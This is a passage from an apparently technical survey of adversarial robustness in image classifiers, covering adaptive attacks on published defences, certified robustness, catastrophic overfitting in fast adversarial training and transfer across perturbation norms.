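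Athalye and colleagues recommend taking the worst result for each image across all attacks, then averaging over the images. The resulting accuracy can never be higher than the accuracy under the strongest single attack. AutoAttack scores its four attacks this way, and the same method applies to repeated runs of one attack from different starting points.

The rule needs care when the defence is random. If a classifier gets an image wrong 5% of the time by chance, an attacker who submits it twenty times has a 64% chance of seeing at least one error. Tramèr, Carlini and colleagues (2020), in *On Adaptive Attacks to Adversarial Example Defenses*, found a classifier that misread unaltered pictures 5–10% of the time by chance. Counting one such error as a success would exaggerate the effect of the perturbation, though one error would be enough for an attacker who can keep resubmitting. For two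 random defences, Athalye and colleagues also tried a stricter rule, counting an attack as successful only if the network was wrong ten times out of ten. Accuracy was still below 10% for one defence and zero for the other.

### The 2018 study

Athalye and colleagues examined the nine defences at ICLR 2018, a leading conference, that claimed white-box robustness without a mathematical proof. Seven relied on what the researchers call obfuscated gradients, a kind of gradient masking that follows from the defence's design. Such gradients give PGD no useful direction, although adversarial examples still exist.

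| Defence | What was wrong with the gradient | Test data | Accuracy under the new attack |
|---|---|---|---|
| Thermometer encoding | Missing or wrong | CIFAR-10 | 0% |
| Input transformations | Missing or wrong, and random | ImageNet | 0% |
| Local intrinsic dimensionality (a detector) | Missing or wrong | CIFAR-10 | 5% |
| Stochastic activation pruning | Random | CIFAR-10 | 0% |
| Random resizing and padding | Random | ImageNet | 0% |
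| PixelDefend | Vanishing | CIFAR-10 | 9% |
| Defense-GAN | Vanishing | MNIST | 55% |
| Cascade adversarial training | Nothing | CIFAR-10 | 15% |
| Adversarial training with PGD | Nothing | CIFAR-10 | 47% |

The CIFAR-10 tests used a perturbation limit of ε = 0.031, or about 8/255, except for the test of cascade adversarial training, which used half that. Tests on the other datasets used their own limits, so the rows are not a ranking.

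Thermometer encoding replaces each pixel value with a row of ones and zeros. With ten levels, 0.66 and 0.69 both become 1111110000. The code changes only when the value crosses a multiple of 0.1, so the gradient is zero almost everywhere and PGD cannot use it. Athalye and colleagues ran the defence unchanged to classify each image, but replaced the steps with smooth ramps when they calculated the gradient. This gradient is slightly wrong, but following it over many small steps still produces adversarial examples. The developers had measured 50% accuracy without adversarial training, and this attack reduced it to zero.

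The researchers attacked defences with random steps by averaging the gradient over many random draws. One such defence, random resizing and padding, changes the size of each picture and adds a border before the network processes it. Its developers had tested an attack on a small set of fixed sizes, which left accuracy at 32.8%, and had dismissed an attack on a larger range as computationally impossible. Averaging over the whole range reduced accuracy to zero.

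PixelDefend uses a generative model to make each image more typical before classifying it. This takes so many successive calculations that the gradient shrinks to almost nothing, and the developers had therefore ruled out an attack on the whole system. Athalye and colleagues attacked it using an approximate gradient, and accuracy fell from the claimed 46% to 9%.

Adversarial training with PGD kept 47%, about what Mądry and colleagues had reported against their own strongest attacks. Athalye and colleagues found no sign of obfuscated gradients, and noted that Mądry and colleagues had already checked for the usual ones:

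- A one-step attack does better than an attack with many steps.
- A black-box attack does better than a white-box one.
- An attack with no limit on the perturbation still fails on some images.
- Random guessing finds adversarial examples where the gradient attack finds none.
- A much larger ε does not make the attack succeed more often.

Each sign means that the gradient attack is missing adversarial examples that exist. Thermometer encoding combined with adversarial training showed the second sign, with 80% accuracy against the developers' white-box attack but only 67% against examples transferred from another network.

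The robustness claimed for cascade adversarial training also held up, but it was much lower. The method trains a network partly on examples made in advance against another network and partly on one-step examples. It had about 15% accuracy at ε = 0.015, where PGD training gives more than 70%.

### The 2020 study

The 2018 results left open whether the problem was careless testing, which developers could fix by running adaptive attacks themselves. In 2020, Tramèr and colleagues tested thirteen defences from three leading conferences, chosen to represent different ideas. The developers of at least three had not tried an adaptive attack of their own, but most had. The researchers reduced the accuracy of all thirteen, mostly to that of an undefended model. The developers of twelve replied and confirmed the results.

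Tramèr and colleagues broke defences with existing techniques, sometimes just by running an ordinary attack properly. One defence trains several networks together and pushes them to disagree about the wrong answers, so that one perturbation will not fool them all. Its developers reported 48% accuracy on CIFAR-10 at ε = 0.01 after ten attack steps. Tripling the step size reduced accuracy to 26%, using 50 steps reduced it to 20%, and using 250 steps reduced it to 10%. Running the attack three times on each image reduced it to 7%. A different attack, which starts from a badly distorted image and works back towards the clean one, reduced it to 5%, and repeating that attack a few times reduced it to zero.

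Another defence gave each class its own code of zeros and ones and trained a separate network to predict each digit. Its developers reported 57% accuracy at ε = 0.031 and nearly 40% at ε = 0.5, and took the decline as evidence against gradient masking. But at ε = 0.5 an attacker can turn every picture into the same grey square, so accuracy on ten classes should have been no better than chance, and the reported figure showed that the attack was failing. The cause was a chain of logarithms and exponentials at the end of the calculation, which made the gradients numerically unstable. When Tramèr and colleagues removed this chain from the attack and targeted each of the nine wrong classes in turn from five starting points, accuracy at ε = 0.031 fell below 5%.

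The hardest case was a defence that the researchers expected to survive. It used an adversarially trained detector for each class. A separate classifier assigned each picture a class, and that class's detector accepted or rejected the picture. The developers' own attack fooled the classifier, then wasted some of the allowed perturbation on raising the scores of the other classes' detectors, which could not reject the picture. An attack that targeted one wrong class at a time, and only that class's detector, reduced robust accuracy from 30% to 11% with the detectors set to reject 5% of clean pictures.

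Several developers had combined their idea with adversarial training and reported an improvement. On CIFAR-10 at 8/255, the adaptive attacks gave a very different result:

| Addition to adversarial training | Reported | Under adaptive attack | Adversarial training alone |
|---|---|---|---|
| Thermometer encoding (2018 study) | 80% | 30% | 47% |
| k-winners-take-all, which zeroes all but the largest outputs of each layer | 50% | 0.16% | over 40% |
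| ME-Net, which drops random pixels and reconstructs the picture | 50% | 32% | over 40% |
| Mixup inference, which blends the input with other pictures | about 57% | 43.9% | 42.5% |

Three of the four additions made the network less robust, and the fourth had almost no effect. Adversarial training depends on the inner attack finding damaging examples. If the added component blocks that attack, the network trains on weak examples and has no protection against an attacker who gets round the component. These results are the strongest evidence in either study that a defence which looks better against standard attacks may be less robust.

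### Why a program can't do the testing

Tramèr and colleagues conclude that people have to design adaptive attacks by hand for each defence because, as an informal rule, someone can build a defence that stops any particular attack without being robust. For instance, rounding a network's output scores very finely leaves its answers almost unchanged but makes the gradient zero or undefined. A plain gradient attack then fails, although an attacker could still estimate the slope by comparing outputs for slightly different inputs.

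A program with a fixed list of attacks therefore has blind spots, and a developer can accidentally build a defence that falls into one. AutoAttack's developers had tested it on four of the same thirteen defences. It only partly broke two that Tramèr and colleagues broke completely, and it can't be run directly on many of the others, such as detectors. Copying an earlier adaptive attack has the same weakness, and Tramèr and colleagues say that developers often did this without working out what needed to change.

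Automatic tests are still useful, because a low score against AutoAttack is enough to reject a defence. A high score does not settle whether the defence is robust, and a failed adaptive attack does not fully settle it either, because someone more skilled may break the defence later. Tramèr and colleagues stopped attacking the per-class detectors because the defence and their attack were both simple, and because doubling the steps and using ten restarts lowered accuracy by only one more percentage point. They acknowledge that deciding when to stop is always an empirical judgement.

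### Certified robustness

Robust accuracy measured by running attacks is only an upper limit on the true figure. Certified accuracy is a lower limit, because it counts only the inputs that the model classifies correctly and for which a proof shows that no allowed perturbation changes the answer.

For a linear classifier, the proof takes one line. The worked example in the section on regularisation had a margin of 1.6 and absolute weights adding up to 3.5, so no attacker who changes each input by less than 1.6/3.5, or about 0.46, can change the answer. Proofs for deep networks are much harder, and Vassilev and colleagues describe two approaches.

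Formal verification checks the network's own arithmetic. Each ReLU unit is either on or off, and once those states are fixed, the network is linear and easy to check. If the perturbation could switch 100 of the units either way, there are up to 2¹⁰⁰, or about 10³⁰, combinations. Some verifiers search these cleverly. Others track a simple shape that encloses every possible value at each layer, which is faster but can fail to prove something that is true. Vassilev and colleagues say that the method is still limited by the amount of computation required, poor scaling to large networks and the narrow range of operations that verifiers support.

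Randomised smoothing makes a proof easier because the classifier's answer is a vote over many copies of the input with Gaussian noise. Moving the input slightly moves the whole cloud of noisy copies by the same amount, and since the old and new clouds overlap, the vote can't change much. If a share p of the copies gets the winning label, and the noise has standard deviation σ, the answer can't change for any perturbation shorter than

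R = σ · Φ⁻¹(p)

where Φ⁻¹ converts a probability into a number of standard deviations. With σ = 0.5 and p = 90%, R is 0.64 on a pixel scale of 0 to 1. The developer estimates p from a sample, so the certificate holds with very high probability, not with certainty. The method works on networks as large as those for ImageNet, but many inputs get no certificate at the size the developer wants, and the noise reduces accuracy.

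A certificate covers only the perturbations in its proof. The radius of 0.64 limits a perturbation's total length. In a CIFAR-10 image, that includes every change of up to about 3/255 per pixel value, but not the largest changes at the usual limit of 8/255, which have a length of 1.74. The certificate also shows only that the model's answer stays the same. As the altered MNIST digits showed, a proof can guarantee the original label on a picture that people now read as a different digit.

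### Are real attackers this good?

The 100 altered pages that got past a phishing detector, described in the first section, are the best-known evidence for the claim in the title of *Real Attackers Don't Compute Gradients* (Apruzzese, Anderson and colleagues, 2023). The detector combines several models that examine a web page's appearance, and security analysts check the pages it cannot classify confidently. *Are Adversarial Phishing Webpages a Threat in Reality?* (Yuan, Hao and colleagues, 2024) reprints the full counts of the attackers' methods. The most common were changing the style of the company's name (25 pages), blurring the logo (23) and cropping (20). Attackers used masking on three pages.

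Vassilev and colleagues report that the identity-checking service ID.me found more than 80,000 attempts to fool it in the second half of 2020, in which people wore masks or showed deepfakes or pictures of someone else. According to *Mitigating Adversarial Gray-Box Attacks Against Phishing Detectors* (2022), real attackers usually know something about a detector but not everything, and very simple changes are often enough to evade it. Researchers have demonstrated more technical attacks on commercial products. In one case, they trained a copy of Proofpoint's email filter and used it to plan an attack.

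An operator who wants to predict next month's losses should therefore not use accuracy under the worst possible attack. But the phishing case is weaker evidence than it first seems, because two researchers inferred the attackers' methods from the finished pages and could not ask the attackers. A blurred logo may be a deliberate trick or a bad copy. The 100 pages also came from those the detector was unsure about, so the sample would not include any page that fooled it completely.

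Crude attackers can also adapt. Yuan and colleagues note that the detector was designed to catch pages that copy a real site perfectly, and these pages got past it by copying imperfectly. The attackers acted after the detector was built and needed only a rough idea of what it detected.

Yuan and colleagues had 470 people judge screenshots of web pages. Pages that had evaded the commercial detector were easier for people to recognise as phishing than ordinary phishing pages were. The researchers also altered pages themselves to attack a detector they had built. Adding typos made pages easier to spot, while small extra images, a new background or a visible password fooled people about as well as unaltered phishing pages did. A phisher has to fool both the detector and the victim, which limits the useful changes in a way that ε does not.

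Crude attacks such as cropping a page or removing its logo are not weaker versions of PGD, because they change many pixels by far more than 8/255. A detector could therefore have excellent robust accuracy at that ε, or even a certificate, and still miss every one of these pages. An adaptive test at a fixed ε can show whether a defence does what its developer claims, but the operator has to check separately whether real attackers stay within that limit.

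## Why does training on weak or stored attacks fail?

Adversarial training makes a network robust only if the inner attack finds examples close to the worst ones in the perturbation set. With a weak attack, the training loss can fall without the network becoming robust. The network may memorise a narrow set of examples, learn to infer the correct label from the perturbation, or change its loss surface so that the attack no longer finds damaging perturbations.

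### Memorising stored examples

A stored example stays the same while training changes the weights and, with them, the most damaging perturbation. For example, the linear classifier from the section on regularisation had weights (2, −1, 0.5), and its worst-case input within 0.25 of (0.6, −0.2, 0.4) was (0.35, 0.05, 0.15). Suppose the developer stores that input and trains on it together with the original. Changing the weights to (2, 3, 3) would raise the margin from 1.6 to 1.8 on the clean input and from 0.725 to 1.3 on the stored one. But the second weight has changed sign, so an attacker would now push the second number down instead of up. The new worst case is (0.35, −0.45, 0.15), which the classifier gets wrong with a margin of −0.2. A fresh inner attack would have found this point at the next training step.

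There is little direct evidence of this in large networks, because researchers have mostly regenerated their examples. *Adversarial Machine Learning at Scale* (Kurakin, Goodfellow and Bengio, 2016), among the first papers to use adversarial training on ImageNet, reports a related result. When ε was fixed during training, the network became robust only to that value, so the researchers drew a new ε for every training image, between 0 and 16 on the 0–255 scale.

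### Label leaking

Kurakin and colleagues also found that an Inception v3 network trained on FGSM examples classified attacked test photographs much more accurately than clean ones. They called this effect label leaking.

FGSM uses the true label to choose the direction of its perturbation. With a two-class linear classifier, it subtracts the same pattern, ε·sign(w), from every image labelled +1 and adds it to every image labelled −1. A network trained on such images can learn to infer the label from the pattern rather than from the picture's content. In a deep network the pattern differs between images, but Kurakin and colleagues believe that a single step is still simple and predictable enough for the network to learn.

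"Adversarial Machine Learning at Scale" defines a label as leaked if the network correctly classifies an adversarial example made with the true label but misclassifies the corresponding example made without it. The adversarially trained MNIST network from 2014 leaked 79 labels on 10,000 test digits at ε = 0.3. Nobody had noticed, because the attack caused far more errors than the leak removed.

Label leaking disappeared when the attack did not use the true label, and when it took many steps. Kurakin and colleagues therefore recommend replacing the true label with the network's prediction, or stepping towards the class with the lowest predicted probability. An attacker can also use these methods, so accuracy that comes from leaked labels gives no protection.

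Removing the leak did not make one-step training safe. The researchers trained Inception v3 on one-step attacks towards the least likely class and tested it at ε = 16/255:

| Attack | Accuracy, ordinary training | Accuracy, one-step adversarial training |
|---|---|---|
| None | 78.4% | 77.6% |
| One step towards the least likely class | 29.5% | 73.9% |
| 20 steps towards the least likely class | 0.7% | 1.5% |

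The network resisted the attack it had trained on almost perfectly and had practically no defence against the same attack in smaller steps.

*Cascade Adversarial Machine Learning Regularized with a Unified Embedding* (2017) also casts doubt on the label-leaking explanation. In its experiments, accuracy was higher on attacked images than on clean ones even when the attack had not used the true label. According to the paper, this happens because moving an image in the direction of the one-step attack can lower the loss after one-step training. If so, the leaked label is only part of the problem, and the network has also changed the attack's direction.

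### How training weakens its own attack

Tramèr, Kurakin and colleagues (2017), in *Ensemble Adversarial Training*, gave the general explanation. One-step training replaces the worst perturbation in the min-max formula with the output of FGSM:

min over θ of E[ L(θ, x_FGSM, y) ]

The weights θ affect this loss in two ways. They determine the loss at the point x_FGSM, and they also determine where that point is, because FGSM follows the network's own gradient. A flexible enough network can therefore reach a minimum in two very different ways:

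- **Robust minimum:** L(θ, x_FGSM, y) ≈ max over δ of L(θ, x + δ, y) ≈ 0. No allowed perturbation causes a high loss.
- **Degenerate minimum:** L(θ, x_FGSM, y) ≪ max over δ of L(θ, x + δ, y). Damaging perturbations exist, but FGSM misses them.

Suppose an input is a single number that the attacker may change by up to 1 in either direction, and the loss looks like this:

| Change to the input | −1 | −0.2 | −0.1 | 0 | +0.1 | +0.5 | +1 |
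|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Loss | 0.10 | 0.10 | 0.15 | 0.10 | 0.05 | 1.00 | 3.00 |

At the clean input, the loss rises to the left and falls to the right, so FGSM moves the input left, all the way to −1. The loss there is only 0.10, though it would be 0.60 if the slope had continued. Training on this point changes almost nothing because its loss is already low. On the right, the loss reaches 3, but FGSM misses it because of a small ripple in the loss around the clean input. This is gradient masking, and the training itself produced it.

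Tramèr and colleagues compare this to reward hacking, in which a system meets its formal objective in a way its designer did not intend.

### The evidence from ImageNet

Tramèr and colleagues examined the Inception v3 network that Kurakin and colleagues had trained on one-step attacks. On 1,000 test images, they compared the loss that a one-step attack reached with the loss that a many-step attack reached. The one-step attack reached 19% of the many-step attack's loss on an ordinary Inception v3 and only 7% on the adversarially trained one. For a larger network, Inception ResNet v2, the share fell from 17% to 8%. (The paper's wording is "within 19%" of the best loss, but the figure makes sense only as the share reached, since a lower number counts as a weaker attack.)

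They also found that the cosine similarity between the one-step and many-step perturbations, which is 1 when they point the same way and 0 when they are at right angles, fell from 0.13 to 0.02. The average size of the input gradient rose from 0.10 to 0.17, so training had not flattened the loss. The penalty described in the section on regularisation should have made the gradient smaller, but that relies on the loss being close to a straight line, and training had produced a network for which this was not true.

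Transferred attacks showed the same problem. An attacker who can see a network's weights should do better than one who can't, and this was true of the ordinary Inception v3, which misclassified 69.6% of its own one-step examples and 43.8% of those made on another network, Inception v4. The reverse was true of the adversarially trained network, which misclassified 36.3% of the examples from Inception v4 but only 26.6% of its own, little more than the 22.0% of clean images it got wrong.

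Inception v4 misclassified 39.2% of the examples made on the ordinary Inception v3 but only 31.1% of those made on the adversarially trained one. Adversarial training had therefore made the attack worse at finding adversarial examples, which accounts for some of the apparent gain in robustness. The 2014 MNIST results were an earlier sign of this, since the adversarially trained network had a slightly higher error rate on examples made on another network (19.6%) than on examples made on itself (17.9%).

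Tramèr and colleagues then wrote an attack that leaves the ripple by first moving every pixel value up or down by ε/2 at random. It calculates the gradient there and takes one step of ε/2. In the sketch above, the slope at +0.5 points right, so an attack that starts there reaches the high loss. On the adversarially trained Inception v3, this attack raised the error rate from 26.6% to 64.8%. An attack with two gradient steps and no random start reached 58.3%, so a random direction was a better guide than the network's gradient close to the image.

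Mądry and colleagues found the same weakness on smaller datasets. Networks trained on FGSM examples with a large ε had poor clean accuracy and no robustness to PGD. They attributed this to overfitting, because FGSM produces "a very restricted set of adversarial examples". When ε is small, the loss is often close enough to linear that FGSM finds nearly the same examples as PGD, and training on them works reasonably well.

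### Examples made on other models

If the trouble is that the network can weaken its own attack, one solution is to take the adversarial examples from networks that it can't influence. This is ensemble adversarial training. Tramèr and colleagues replaced half of the images in each batch with one-step examples. They made these either on the network in training or on one of several finished networks, chosen at random for each batch. They then attacked the result with examples from networks that had played no part in training:

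| Training of Inception v3 | Error on clean images | Error on its own one-step examples | Worst error on transferred examples |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 22.0% | 69.6% | 51.2% |
| One-step adversarial training | 22.0% | 26.6% | 40.8% |
| Ensemble, two finished networks | 23.6% | 30.0% | 34.0% |
| Ensemble, three finished networks | 24.2% | 43.3% | 33.4% |

Ensemble training improved robustness to transferred attacks and made the network's own gradients more informative. The one-step attack reached 13% and 18% of the highest loss found on the two ensemble-trained networks, compared with 7% after one-step training. An ensemble-trained Inception ResNet v2 came first among 70 entries in the opening round of a 2017 competition, in which the attackers could not see the defences.

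Ensemble adversarial training does not protect against white-box attackers. Attacks with many steps, or with a random first step, were about as effective against the ensemble-trained networks as against the network trained on one-step attacks. Mądry and colleagues say that PGD reliably finds adversarial examples for ensemble-trained networks. Tramèr and colleagues did not claim white-box robustness. Their theoretical guarantee covers only future black-box attacks that are, on average, not much stronger than the attacks used in training.

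Because the finished networks do not change, a developer can calculate their gradients once for the whole training set and store the resulting attacks as part of the training data. As one would expect from the linear example, the trained network then has some resistance to similar examples but little to an attack computed on its final weights.

### Random starts and fast adversarial training

Tramèr and colleagues trained an MNIST network on their new attack, which uses a random start. The network had more than 90% accuracy against that attack but only 18.0% against 20 steps of PGD.

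Wong, Rice and Kolter (2020), in *Fast is better than free*, had much more success with a slightly different version, now known as fast adversarial training. Their attack starts from a random point anywhere in the perturbation set, takes one longer step, and moves any pixel value that has gone too far back to the limit. Each batch needs two gradient calculations, one for the attack and one for the weights, so the method costs about twice as much as ordinary training. They trained CIFAR-10 networks at ε = 8/255 and tested them with 50 steps of PGD and ten restarts:

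| Training attack | Clean accuracy | Accuracy under PGD | Minutes of training |
|---|---|---|---|
| One step of 8/255 from the clean image | 85.18% | 0.00% | 12 |
| One step of 8/255 from a random start | 85.32% | 44.01% | 12 |
| One step of 10/255 from a random start | 83.81% | 46.06% | 12 |
| One step of 16/255 from a random start | 86.05% | 0.00% | 12 |
| Seven steps of PGD | 82.46% | 50.69% | 69 |

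Both attacks with a result of zero change every pixel value by the maximum allowed, +8 or −8. An ordinary FGSM step of 8 from the clean image does this directly. A step of 16 from any starting point between −8 and +8 reaches or passes the limit, and the attack then clips the change back to it. A step of 8 from a random start often stops short of the limit. For example, a change that starts at −5 ends at +3.

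Andriushchenko and Flammarion (2020), in *Understanding and Improving Fast Adversarial Training*, argue that the random start helps because it shortens the perturbation, and the loss is closer to a straight line over a shorter distance. For a step of size ε, the average length is about 82% of FGSM's if the direction of the slope does not depend on the starting point. From tests with a modified form of PGD training, they concluded that making the training examples more varied, which Wong and colleagues had suggested was the benefit of the random start, was not crucial. They also found that the random start stops working at larger ε, as their explanation predicts.

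### The sudden collapse

Wong and colleagues called the failure in the zero rows catastrophic overfitting. Partway through training, accuracy under PGD drops to almost nothing, often within a single epoch (one pass through the training images), while accuracy against the one-step training attack stays high or rises. Robust overfitting, described earlier, is a much slower decline. According to *SORA* (2026), the collapse is more common in one-step training but not confined to it.

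A random start mostly delays the collapse. In *Prior-Guided Adversarial Initialization for Fast Adversarial Training* (Jia, Zhang and colleagues, 2022), it delayed the collapse from about the 20th epoch to the 70th. Fast adversarial training often works because it finishes before then. Stopping a run early also helps, but it leaves clean accuracy low. When Wong and colleagues trained a network using FGSM without a random start and stopped before the collapse, it had 38.86% accuracy under PGD and only 71.14% on clean images.

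In *Towards Understanding Fast Adversarial Training* (2020), the researchers removed the random start from fast training and ran PGD training for a few batches whenever the network collapsed. The network collapsed and recovered several times and ended up robust, while the usual fast method collapsed permanently after about 15,000 batches. They concluded that fast training depends on being able to recover from collapse, and that a random start is one way to recover.

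In *Catastrophic Overfitting is Weight Drift the Training Loss Cannot See*, Pan (2026) retrained a CIFAR-10 network with plain FGSM at ε = 8/255 and saved the weights every 100 batches. The network's robustness collapsed between two saved copies. Accuracy under ten steps of PGD fell from 44% to 11%, while clean accuracy rose from 73% to 80%. The cosine similarity between the training attack and a PGD attack fell from 0.82 to 0.00. In a second measurement, taken every 50 batches, the similarity began to decline 200–300 batches before the accuracy fell, so a log with one entry per epoch would miss the earlier decline.

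Accuracy under three steps of PGD rose to 86% while accuracy under ten steps collapsed. A developer who monitors training with a weak attack would therefore think the network was improving.

Pan also tested whether the training loss differs between the robust network and the collapsed one. A running average of the weights stayed robust throughout the collapse. Pan moved the weights in a straight line from this average to the collapsed values, generating new attacks at each point. The training loss varied by no more than 7.5% in either direction, while the network lost 69–77% of its accuracy under PGD. This comes close to directly demonstrating the two minima that Tramèr and colleagues described. Because the training loss is almost the same for both networks, gradient descent has little tendency to move back to the robust one.

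Researchers disagree about what changes inside a network when it collapses. *Identifying and Understanding Cross-Class Features in Adversarial Training* (2025) reports that a collapsed network has lost almost all the features that several classes share. *Unveiling the Backdoor Mechanism Hidden Behind Catastrophic Overfitting in Fast Adversarial Training* (2026) compares the one-step perturbation to the trigger in a backdoor attack, which is a pattern that an attacker plants in the training data so that the finished model reacts to it. This resembles label leaking, where the network also responds to the perturbation itself. These accounts could all describe the same event, and none of them yet predicts which training runs will collapse.

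### How well do the newer repairs work?

Most repairs change the attack's starting point or step size, or add a term to the loss that keeps the surface smooth. You and Lee (2025), in *Quadratic Upper Bound for Boosting Robustness*, chose the second approach. They keep the one-step attack but train on a number that is always at least as large as the loss on the perturbed image:

L(f(x)) + (f(x + δ) − f(x)) · ∇L + ¼‖f(x + δ) − f(x)‖²

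Here f(x) is the network's class scores before it converts them to probabilities, and ∇L is the gradient of the loss with respect to those scores. Suppose a network gives the right class a score of 2 and the wrong one 0, and the attack changes both to 0.5. The ordinary loss on the perturbed image is 0.69. The three terms are 0.13, 0.24 and 0.63, which add up to 0.99 before rounding. The extra 0.30 penalises the network for letting the scores move so far.

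You and Lee report that adding this loss to existing fast methods significantly improves robustness and makes the loss surface smoother. But the bound applies only to the perturbation that the attack found, so one that the attack missed can still have a higher loss.

Pan and Yao (2026), in *FastAT Benchmark*, compared more than twenty methods using the same network design, the same 100 epochs and no additional data. These are some of the CIFAR-10 results under AutoAttack at ε = 8/255, averaged over three runs:

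| Method | Robust accuracy | Training time |
|---|---|---|
| FGSM from the clean image | 37.28% ± 0.30 | 33 minutes |
| FGSM from a random start | 43.09% ± 5.33 | 32 minutes |
| LIET, which removes label information from training | 49.99% ± 0.15 | 43 minutes |
| NuAT, which penalises changes in the scores across a batch | 50.10% ± 0.18 | 49 minutes |
| PGD training with averaged weights | 50.49% ± 0.15 | 117 minutes |

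The best fast methods almost match PGD training in less than half the time. Results were mixed on Tiny-ImageNet, a harder dataset with more classes and larger images. LIET scored 19.88% and PGD training 19.77%, but NuAT fell to 10.20%. Pan is also one of LIET's developers, so an independent comparison would be useful.

The scores also don't show how often the methods collapse, because for every run Pan and Yao kept the version of the network with the best accuracy under ten steps of PGD on held-back images. That version usually comes from before the collapse, which is why plain FGSM scores 37% instead of zero. This selection can still fail. One method, ELLE, averaged 32.46% with a standard deviation of 25.27, probably because one of its three runs had almost no robustness under AutoAttack despite passing the PGD check.

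Pan's own repair uses a running average of the weights. After each epoch, the program measures accuracy on held-out images under ten steps of PGD. If accuracy has fallen more than 8 points below its best value, the program replaces the current weights with the average. On CIFAR-10, the underlying training method collapsed in two of four runs without this reset and in none of four with it. With the reset, average accuracy under AutoAttack was 50.45%, about the same as PGD training with averaged weights, and training took roughly half the time.

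Four runs are too few to show that the problem is solved, because Pan calculates that the result is consistent with a collapse rate as high as 53%. The timing of the reset also matters. In one run, a threshold of 10 points instead of 8 delayed the reset by a single epoch. By then the average had also deteriorated, and the network finished with 7.94% accuracy. The reset can't rescue plain FGSM training, because there the average drifts along with the weights.

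All these tests used standard attacks, so nobody has shown how the repaired networks would do against an attack designed for them. Pan also found one run, trained without the reset, whose collapse did not show up on the held-back images. Its accuracy on those images under ten steps of PGD stayed high while its robustness on the test images disappeared.

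## What happens when the attacker uses a perturbation that was not trained on?

A strong inner attack avoids the collapses described in the previous section, but it searches only the perturbation set the developer chose. A low training loss therefore does not imply robustness to inputs outside that set.

Protection can end abruptly just beyond the perturbation size used in training. The MNIST network that Mądry and colleagues trained at ε = 0.3 was at least as accurate at smaller values of ε, but its accuracy dropped sharply just past 0.3. Schott, Rauber and colleagues (2018), in *Towards the first adversarially robust neural network model on MNIST*, ran a large collection of attacks on the released network and found that its accuracy fell from 88% at ε = 0.3 to 50% at about 0.34.

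### A network that ignores faint pixels

Tramèr and Boneh (2019), in *Adversarial Training and Robustness for Multiple Perturbations*, looked inside networks of this kind and found a likely reason. Almost all the filters in the first layer have very small weights. The three exceptions each have one large weight and act as a threshold on a pixel's brightness. In one of Mądry and colleagues' networks, one of these filters computes

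ReLU(1.34 · (x − 0.3))

where x is the brightness of a pixel from 0 to 1. A black pixel gives an output of 0, and so does a black pixel that an attacker has brightened to 0.3. At full brightness the output is 0.94. Most pixels in an MNIST image are black, so an attacker limited to 0.3 can hardly ever switch this filter on. Beyond 0.3 the filter turns on and overrides the signal from the small weights.

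This defends well against the attack used in training, but it works because of how MNIST looks. In "Ensemble Adversarial Training", Tramèr and colleagues note that over 80% of the pixels in an average MNIST image are exactly 0 or 1. They rounded every pixel to black or white before passing the image to an ordinary network, and got robustness similar to that of Mądry and colleagues' network. Schott and colleagues' version of the rounding did less well, with 64% accuracy at ε = 0.3, and its accuracy also fell to 50% at about ε = 0.34.

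### Changing how the size is measured

Unlike the ℓ∞ limit, a limit on the perturbation's length (ℓ₂) or on the sum of its absolute changes (ℓ₁) lets an attacker change a few pixels a lot. With an ℓ₁ limit of 10, the attacker can turn ten black pixels white.

Mądry and colleagues reported that their MNIST network also resisted ℓ₂ perturbations, even at a length of 4.5. They tested this with PGD, but the network's threshold filters give PGD no gradient at black pixels. At a length of 1.5, Schott and colleagues found that the network had 88% accuracy under an ℓ₂ version of PGD but 37% under the boundary attack, which uses only the network's predicted labels. All their ℓ₂ attacks together reduced accuracy to 35%, compared with 8% for an ordinary network.

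Adversarial training made the network more vulnerable to an attacker who could change a few pixels by any amount. When the attacker could change any 12 of the 784 pixels, the adversarially trained network's accuracy fell to 0%, while an ordinary network's fell to 19%. Changing four pixels was typically enough to fool the adversarially trained network, compared with nine for the ordinary one.

Sharma and Chen (2017), in *Attacking the Madry Defense Model with L1-based Adversarial Examples*, made a similar point about a public competition to break the Madry model. The rules capped the change to each pixel at 0.3. Without that cap, adversarial examples made by attacking other models with an ℓ₁ method also fooled the Madry model, and the changes were hard to see.

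Tramèr and Boneh trained one MNIST network for each norm and tested each network on all three, with attacks that use gradients and attacks that don't. Each figure is the share of 1,000 test digits that survived every attack of that type:

| Perturbations in training | ℓ∞, 0.3 | ℓ₂, 2 | ℓ₁, 10 |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.0% | 8.5% | 12.4% |
| ℓ∞ | 91.1% | 11.3% | 12.1% |
| ℓ₂ | 0.4% | 71.8% | 68.0% |
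| ℓ₁ | 0.0% | 50.6% | 78.5% |

Networks trained on ℓ∞ perturbations were about as vulnerable to ℓ₁ and ℓ₂ attacks as networks with no adversarial training. Training on ℓ₁ perturbations protected fairly well against ℓ₂ attacks, and vice versa, but neither gave practically any defence against ℓ∞ attacks.

On CIFAR-10, robustness transferred better from ℓ₁ to ℓ∞ perturbations than from ℓ∞ to ℓ₁. A network trained on ℓ∞ perturbations of 4/255 had 71.0% accuracy against them and 16.4% against ℓ₁ perturbations of 2,000/255, which are large enough to change about eight colour values from one extreme to the other. The network trained on the ℓ₁ perturbations had 66.2% accuracy against them and 53.4% against the ℓ∞ perturbations.

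### When one limit covers another

Robustness is guaranteed to carry over only when the new perturbation set lies inside the old one and the network is robust to everything in the old one. An ℓ∞ set with ε = 0.3 contains every perturbation with an ℓ₂ length of up to 0.3, since no single pixel can change by more than the total length. It doesn't contain every perturbation with an ℓ₂ length of up to 1.5, because turning two black pixels white changes each by 1 and has a length of only 1.41. The ℓ₂ set of radius 1.5 doesn't contain the ℓ∞ set either, because changing all 784 pixels by 0.3 gives a length of 8.4.

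When two perturbation sets overlap but neither contains the other, how well robustness transfers between them has to be measured. The ℓ₁ and ℓ₂ limits both allow large changes to a few pixels, which probably explains why the two MNIST networks did well against each other's attacks.

### Rotations, shifts and ordinary damage

Turning a picture slightly can change the pixels near edges and fine detail so much that the result falls outside all of these limits, though a person barely notices. Tramèr and Boneh tried every combination of small rotations and shifts, up to 30 degrees and 3 pixels. An ordinary CIFAR-10 network had 5.9% accuracy against them. The ℓ∞-trained network had about 9%, compared with 71.0% against the perturbations it was trained on. A network trained on rotations and shifts instead had about 83% accuracy against them, but 0% against ℓ∞ perturbations.

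Attackers can also rotate an image before running a standard attack. Tramèr and colleagues rotated an MNIST digit by 20 degrees and then ran FGSM in several small steps. This evaded both the network that Mądry and colleagues had trained and the ordinary network with rounded pixels.

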